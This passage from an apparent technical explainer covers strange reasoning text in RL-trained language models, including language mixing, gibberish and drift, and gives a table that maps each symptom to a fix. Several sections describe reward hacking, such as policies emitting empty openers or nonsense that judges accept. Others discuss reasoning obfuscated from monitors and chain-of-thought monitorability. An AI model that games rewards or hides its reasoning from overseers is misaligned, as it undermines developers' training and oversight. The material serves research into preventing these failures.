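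Li and colleagues found that R1 switched language in 27.1% of its answers to Chinese prompts, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without the language reward, did so in 10.9%. This contradicts DeepSeek's account, and Li and colleagues suspect that the difference arose because they always took the most likely token when generating answers. But R1 wrote less foreign text overall, at 0.38% of tokens against 0.82% for R1-Zero. This is consistent with the language reward, which scores the share of foreign words and not the number of switches. However, R1 also learned from readable example solutions that R1-Zero never saw, and these could explain the lower share too.

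### How useless text can spread

Text can also become more common without helping, because reinforcing a successful answer makes all its tokens more likely, including any that were there by accident. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

This account is incomplete, because the accidents should cancel out on average. Suppose that after some good reasoning, the policy writes a pointless word with probability 0.1, and the word has no effect on the answer. When a successful answer contains the word, the update pushes the word's logit up by 0.9 times the answer's weight. When a successful answer doesn't contain it, the update pushes the logit down by 0.1 times the weight. The average push is

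0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0

A useless habit must therefore spread for some other reason. It could spread by luck, since a run samples only a few answers per problem, or the model could carry it over from contexts where it did help. The biased token weights that Dong and colleagues studied could also favour it. Once the habit appears in every answer, the updates have no answers without it for comparison.

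Li and colleagues observed language mixing increase in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO training. On English problems, the share of sampled answers that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800, while the average score rose from 0.32 to 0.69. At the first four checkpoints, mixed answers scored between 0.14 and 0.26 higher than single-language answers, so the updates would have tended to favour them. At step 1,200, mixed answers scored slightly lower. That reversal may be noise, because the reported figures are consistent with only 64 answers per checkpoint, which would mean only nine single-language answers at that step. After step 1,800, no single-language answers remained for comparison, so mixing would have persisted whether or not it still helped.

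Gibberish can follow the same path. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, Bronson Schoen points to an open-weight code model that Meta researchers trained with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Gibberish usually earned less reward, so it became rarer at first. Later it could become more common again, especially in long software-engineering tasks, because training reinforced some successful answers that contained it. The reversal likely happened because a stronger policy can recover from a burst of gibberish and still finish the task.

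Meta's researchers responded by discarding every answer containing a token that was both rare and very unlikely when the model chose it. They counted a token as rare if its number was above 100,000 in a vocabulary of 128,256, since higher numbers mark rarer tokens. They counted it as unlikely if its probability was below about one in a million, which is 7.4 times lower than if the model had picked a token at random. A model seldom picks such a token unless it is spreading its probability very widely. The filter stopped the growth of gibberish and worked better than filters based on probability and position alone.

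Discarding answers did not remove the loops in the rStar2-Agent project. At Meta, however, gibberish was increasing because it was rewarded when it succeeded, so removing that reward was enough.

### Six explanations for strange reasoning

1a3orn's post lists six possible causes of strange reasoning and suggests what we would expect to see from each. The causes can overlap, and 1a3orn expects their influence to change during training.

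| Explanation | How it works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | The odd tokens carry reasoning more efficiently than ordinary words | Removing them hurts performance a lot, and their frequencies follow the same statistical law (Zipf–Mandelbrot) as words in human languages |
| Spandrels (accidental by-products) | Training reinforces useless tokens that happened to accompany good reasoning | Removing them hurts little or not at all |
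| Context refresh | Filler pushes a stale line of thought further back and makes room for a new one | The tokens come in large chunks, removing them hurts somewhat, and models with access to tools write fewer of them |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from human readers | The tokens are more common on tasks where people are likely to check the reasoning |
| Natural drift | Nothing holds the language in place, so it wanders | Penalising the odd text costs no performance |
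| Conflicting shards | Separately learned habits clash when they are active together | The tokens appear on unusual questions and don't increase much during training |

1a3orn is most sceptical of the explanation that models obfuscate their reasoning deliberately, and tested it using "marinade", a favourite word of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The word was 8,344 times more common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles than in ordinary human text, but only 6,943 times more common in its reasoning about alignment puzzles, where o3 had more reason to expect scrutiny. If o3 used the word to hide its thoughts, it should have used it more often in the alignment puzzles.

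The evidence on language mixing doesn't favour a single explanation in the table. The steady rise in mixing during training counts against conflicting shards. The 5.6-point drop on MATH-500 supports the useful-language explanation, or perhaps context refresh, while the single-switch experiment fits spandrels better, since three-quarters of the switches made no difference. 1a3orn thinks natural drift can't be the whole explanation, because penalising odd text does seem to lower performance somewhat. However, DeepSeek's ablation found lower performance only in coding, and a penalty can also lower performance just by competing with the main reward.

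Removing the tokens is the most direct of these tests, but as with blocking a language, the model might do slightly worse simply because its text no longer looks like what it usually writes. Jozdien, who wrote *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, raised this problem in a reply. Jozdien favours a version of the spandrel explanation in which the odd tokens carry no meaning but still help slightly, perhaps by giving the model extra steps of computation. Removing them should then also hurt performance a little, and the two effects are hard to tell apart.

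Another commenter, emanuelr, doubts that natural drift is likely, because PPO and GRPO discourage the model from moving far from where it started. That holds only while the KL penalty is in force. Meta's run had none, and DeepSeek's reference model was updated along with the policy. emanuelr adds that a penalty can itself cause odd behaviour, as when a simulated lunar lander trained with PPO keeps firing its rockets after landing because that resembles its initial random behaviour.

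### Is drift the default?

By 2026, researchers in online forums were debating whether reasoning drifts away from ordinary language by default when developers reward only outcomes. Those who think it does point to R1-Zero, whose mixed languages led DeepSeek to add countermeasures, and to o3, which used ordinary words with new meanings. They suspect that models with readable reasoning had some training that shaped it. Sceptics reply that many newer models that are more capable than o3 still reason in nearly plain English, so drift may depend on the starting model and the training setup.

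DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning gets terser as an answer goes on, dropping verbs and spaces, and sometimes includes Chinese, even though DeepSeek trained it with a language-consistency reward. Training also penalized length, which could favor a shorthand that saved tokens, but in two examples the shorthand used more. In one puzzle the model abbreviated the names of animals, turning "Dog", which takes one token, into "Dg", which takes two. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. Elsewhere, a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a typical slip for someone typing on a phonetic keyboard. These examples suggest that, at least here, the model was imitating people's hurried notes rather than inventing a more efficient language.

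Claude's unusually readable reasoning is weak evidence for either side. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Rewarding a model based partly on its reasoning can push that reasoning towards readable English even if nobody intends this. But training on the reasoning doesn't reliably make it readable. Repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" apparently became more common in o3 after safety training that worked directly on its reasoning.

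Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a conflict between capability and readability across 12 open models. They tested whether weaker models could finish a problem when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker ones less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). Skipped steps also lower the score, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean strange language.

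Reports on newer models still describe some mixing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, includes tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research. Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, but they were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into loops. According to a second-hand account by Belshaw (2026), Anthropic similarly observed that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sometimes used invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis during long training tasks, then returned to ordinary language when answering people.

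## Which fix does each diagnosis call for?

Each cause needs a different fix, and the wrong fix can waste a training run or make the text worse. Some runs fail from one cause and then another, so developers have to fix both.

### Reward hacking: retrain the judge

When a policy has found worthless text that a judge accepts, developers can train the judge to reject it. Zhao and colleagues did this after their policy had learned to answer almost every question with "Thought Process:". They started with 160,000 answers that another team had collected and Qwen2.5-72B had labelled correct or incorrect. For 20,000 of these items, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution and kept only its first sentence, which typically states only what the solution has to find. They labelled these sentences NO, then fine-tuned judges called Master-RM on the combined 180,000 examples.

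The table gives each judge's false-positive rate on the ten empty responses described earlier, across the same five benchmarks. Multi-sub RM has the same base model as the smaller Master-RM and learned from the same 160,000 answers, so the difference between them shows the effect of the fragments.

| Judge | Extra training | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the failed run | None | 66.8% | 90.9% |
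| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM (7B) | The same answers and 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM (32B) | The same answers and 20,000 fragments | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Ordinary labelled answers accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the 7B model's average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The fragments mainly reduced the worst case. They were all sentences and included none of the ten test responses, yet the rate for a blank space on NaturalReasoning fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. The judge had apparently learned to reject empty answers in general.

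A general lesson matters because blocking individual strings doesn't work well. Zhao and colleagues found that "mental process", a phrase close in meaning to "thought process", got a YES from GPT-4o on 16.1% of the GSM8K problems. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the string a policy was using, the policy switched to another.

The retraining did little harm to ordinary judging. Master-RM (7B) and Multi-sub RM agreed equally well with GPT-4o. On one benchmark of judging accuracy, Master-RM scored 94.45% and Multi-sub RM scored 95.00%. On a harder version, Master-RM scored 84.40% and Multi-sub RM scored 82.50%.

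Zhao and colleagues' main results come from testing the judge on fixed strings, not from training a new policy against it. Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure gives a rough idea of what would happen in training. In their main experiment, no string spread if the judge rewarded fewer than about 1.9 copies of it per training step. Suppose a policy writes an empty opener in 2% of its 256 answers per step. The judge would reward about 3.4 of them at Qwen2.5-72B's average rate and about 0.15 at Master-RM's worst rate. Even with Master-RM, the policy might still find an untested string that the judge rewards more often.

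Developers can treat gibberish the same way. If the reward model learned from comparisons, they can pair gibberish from the failed run with ordinary answers to the same prompts and mark the ordinary answers as better.

### Reward hacking: bound the reward

Developers can also limit how much any text can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces the reward model's score r with

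training reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of the reference model's own answer to the same prompt. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the policy's answer. An answer that scores the same as the reference answer earns 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 8 points higher earns 0.9997. Most of the available reward therefore comes from modest improvements, and extreme scores add almost nothing.

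In the odds test, the suspect text that scored 8 points above a normal answer had a break-even β of 0.133. PAR shrinks the 8 points to 0.5, which lowers the break-even β to about 0.008. Fu and colleagues used a β of 0.005, which would still have been slightly too low for that text.

Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward also removes the danger from heavy-tailed errors. With PAR, the policy that gained about 1,000 points of average reward from one overrated answer in a thousand would gain at most 0.0005.

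Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, using PPO with several ways of treating the reward. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the average | 0.0% |
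| Subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescale to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest scores | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running average, so the ceiling rose as the policy's scores did. A fixed ceiling of 5 points reduced the hacking in another of the paper's experiments. The failures in this study were mostly bad answers, often long ones, and it's unclear from the paper how many were gibberish. People broadly agreed with the LLM judges. In a check on 200 answers from PAR runs on another dataset, two of the researchers preferred the trained model 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, and GPT-5-nano preferred it 68.5% of the time.

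A bounded reward has a drawback when very large gains are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge profits or avoid huge losses if developers clipped its reward. In RLHF, an excellent answer would earn hardly more than a good one under a bounded reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is keeping the policy good for longer.

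### Reward hacking: subtract the uncertainty

Reward models are less reliable on text unlike their training data, so developers can lower the reward wherever the model's score seems uncertain. Abahana scored each answer four times, each time switching off a random tenth of the units in the part of the reward model that produces the score. The standard deviation of the four scores, u, measures the uncertainty. The policy trained on r − λu, up to a constant scaling factor, where r is the reward and λ sets the size of the penalty.

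Without the penalty, 14.45% of the transitions between checkpoints were labeled reward hacking. The share was 11.33% with λ at 0.1 (95% confidence interval for the change, −8.98 to +2.73 points) and 10.94% with λ at 0.5 (−9.38 to +2.34 points). Both intervals include zero, so the penalty may have had no effect. The counts discussed earlier suggest that chance could also explain many of the labels themselves. Abahana calls the result directional evidence and says a stronger claim would need repeated runs with different seeds.

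Making the penalty five times stronger removed only one more reward-hacking label out of 256 transitions. The number of transitions in which both the reward and the judge's score rose was 26 without a penalty, 27 with the weaker penalty and 19 with the stronger one. The four scores also come from variants of one network with the same training data, so they may all overrate the same word salad. The measured uncertainty would then be low and the penalty small.

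### Optimization collapse: go back and repair the updates

A badly collapsed policy is hard to recover through further training, so developers need to return to a checkpoint from before the damage. They should also restore the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, and the value model if they use PPO, since the damage can persist in both.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint was not enough by itself in Dong and colleagues' runs, so developers also have to change whatever damaged the updates. If the ablations point to training-inference mismatch, they can use a matched sampler or importance sampling, and if the ablations point to the step size, they can lower the learning rate or make fewer updates per batch. The checkpoint may need to come from well before the first bad text, because a mismatch can start growing before other measurements look unusual.

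Replacing the reward model won't fix degenerate text, since the old model wasn't rewarding it. A stricter judge can make the problem worse, because GRPO gives each passing answer more weight when fewer answers in its group pass.

The scale of the reward is an exception. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B with PPO on unshaped rewards. Between about steps 1,500 and 2,500, the reward rose while the win rate fell, which is reward hacking. After about step 2,600, the reward collapsed and the win rate dropped to zero. Llama-3.1-8B went through a similar sequence, but both models stayed stable when trained with PAR.

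Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards harm the value model. It learns by minimising squared error, so widely spread rewards are harder to learn, and its errors feed into the policy's updates. PAR keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 0.25. It helped less under GRPO, which has no value model, as we'd expect if this explanation is right. A new reward model with equally large scores wouldn't fix the problem, even if it ranked answers perfectly.

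Runs like these need two repairs. A checkpoint from step 2,500 would be a poor place to restart because the policy was already hacking the reward by then.

The opposite mistake is to treat reward hacking as a collapse. If Zhao and colleagues had only lowered the learning rate and restarted, the judge would still have accepted "Thought Process:" nine times out of ten, so the policy would probably have learned to output it again, only later.

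### Reward-neutral drift: decide whether readability matters

Drift doesn't always need fixing. If a model mixes languages in reasoning that nobody reads and its answers are good, developers can leave it alone. But safety is one reason to care about drift. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning in human language lets people check for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper warns that this opportunity may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their training choices affect it.

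Keeping the reasoning readable may reduce performance somewhat, as DeepSeek's small loss in coding suggests. The 53% loss of accuracy in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* is weaker evidence because of the problem with the study's host.

The larger risk is that a readability score becomes one more target for the policy to hack. A 2025 forum post, *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, shows how easily this happens. The author wanted to know whether a small model could learn reasoning that was unreadable but useful, so the reward favoured unreadable text. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated each piece of reasoning from 0 (ordinary mathematics) to 1 (illegible), and in one run the reward for a correctly formatted answer was

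0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness)

A correct answer earned a reward of 0.5 with ordinary working and 2.5 with illegible working. The policy learned to write a long stretch of nonsense, such as "endogamy endorance endogamy", and then solve the problem in plain mathematics. The rater gave the whole text a high illegibility score, despite an instruction in its prompt to ignore distractors.

The author then wrote a stricter prompt, which told the rater to pick out the lines that looked most like ordinary mathematics and rate only those. The policy didn't learn to exploit this prompt, even after training ten times longer than it had needed to exploit the weaker one. It got stuck producing nonsense, and its accuracy never came close to that of readable reasoning. The experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the author warns that larger models might behave differently.

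A policy could game a reward for readable text by putting a tidy paragraph next to unreadable working, much as M-Thinker gamed its reward with Thai words. The working would still be unreadable, and the developers would no longer be able to use the reward to measure readability.

Keeping the score out of the reward avoids most of this pressure. Developers can still use the score to compare checkpoints or to pause a run when the score drops. If they do reward readability, they need a second judge with different instructions to check the result.

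Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training only on final outputs can change the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. And because the output depends on the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning. The reasoning can then be readable but omit what a monitor needs.

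### Software faults: test the signs before each run

Developers can catch a sign error like OpenAI's by passing known numbers through the reward code. Suppose an answer scores r = 2, its log-probability is −40 under the policy and −50 under the reference model, and β is 0.1. The penalty should be 0.1 × 10 = 1, and each combination of signs on the reward and the penalty gives a different total.

| Sign of the reward | Sign of the KL penalty | Total |
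|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| Flipped | Right | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Right | Flipped | 2 + 1 = +3 |
| Flipped | Flipped | −2 + 1 = −1 |

OpenAI's bug would have produced −3. The reward and the penalty need to differ in size in this test, because if both were 1, the correct code and the code with both signs flipped would each give 0.

The test of the penalty needs made-up log-probabilities or a policy that has already moved away from the reference model. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty is zero whatever its sign and the test would miss an error in it.

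Made-up numbers don't test the reward model, so developers still need the earlier check that compares a clearly good text with a clearly bad one. A sign error can also occur later, in the code that turns rewards into updates. To test this code, developers can give the trainer one good and one bad answer to the same prompt, take one small training step, and check that the good answer has become more likely relative to the bad one.

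These tests should come before every training run, since even a routine code change can flip a sign. They don't catch every fault, so people who read the samples also need a way to halt training, such as the temporary pause suggested earlier for labellers.

After correcting a sign error, developers should restart from a checkpoint that was not trained with the faulty code. Retraining won't fix a serving fault, because new weights on the same server would still produce garbled text.

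### What a KL penalty and early stopping do

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage from a hack, a collapse or drift, but doesn't fix the cause. In the five-text example with a flipped reward, the best policy wrote explicit text 98% of the time at β = 0.5. Raising β to 2 would cut that to about 9%, but explicit text would still be nearly nine times as common as under the reference model, because the reward would still favor it.

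A stronger divergence penalty can help against ordinary reward hacking. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, from 0.01 to 0.1, the training reward fell and the win rate rose. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that score highly on Starling 7B, an open reward model. The best one they found was so improbable that writing it in 1% of answers would add over 13 nats of divergence and only about 0.02 points of reward. Even at a β of 0.002, the penalty would exceed the added reward.

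The penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed, and adjusting β to hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, probably doesn't help. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its normal answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks raise the average reward but use up allowed divergence, so the policy has to save it elsewhere. Once the hacks supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses less reward than hacking less often. Kwa and colleagues think quality then probably falls back to about the level of the starting model.

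Light tails don't guarantee better answers either. Kwa and colleagues' proof that quality improves also assumes that the reward's errors are unrelated to the true quality of the answers. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the assumption fails in practice.

Early stopping also limits the damage from several causes. It keeps a checkpoint from before the hack, the collapse or the worst of the drift, but further training with the same setup will run into the same problem. It also depends on knowing when to stop. With unshaped rewards, Gemma2-2B's training reward kept climbing after about 10,000 steps while its win rate declined, so the reward curve did not show when to stop. Gemma2-9B started hacking at about step 1,500, so a stopping point that suits one model can be far too late for another. With PAR, the reward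 levelled off while the win rate was still high, and Fu and colleagues suggest stopping at that plateau.

### From symptom to fix

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while an independent judge's score falls | Reward hacking | A frozen copy of the reward function scores the bad text above normal answers, by enough to cover any KL penalty | Retrain the judge on the bad text or bound the reward |
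| Answers shrink to a few words and the KL divergence surges, but the reward stays high | Reward hacking | The judge accepts the same words as an answer to unrelated questions | Retrain the judge on empty answers |
| Training reward and the judge's score both fall | Optimization collapse | With a lower learning rate or a matched sampler, the reward passes the old breaking point and the text stays readable | Return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the updates |
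| Reward rises as the text gets worse, then crashes | Reward hacking followed by collapse | Samples from just before the crash already contain the hack | Repair the reward and restart from before the hack |
| Languages mix or odd words spread while reward and accuracy hold up | Reward-neutral drift, or mixing that helps | Drift also appears when developers shuffle the rewards, and blocking the odd tokens costs little accuracy | Leave it alone, or add a KL penalty or a small language reward and check the result with a separate judge |
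| Fluent text that does the opposite of what developers wanted | Flipped sign on the reward | Known good answers score below known bad ones in the full reward code | Correct the code and restart from an unaffected checkpoint |
| Random tokens, whatever the reward | Flipped sign on the KL penalty | The text breaks down even with a constant reward | Correct the code and restart from an unaffected checkpoint |
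| Garbled text from one host only | Fault in the serving code | The same weights produce readable text on other software | Repair the serving code and keep the weights |
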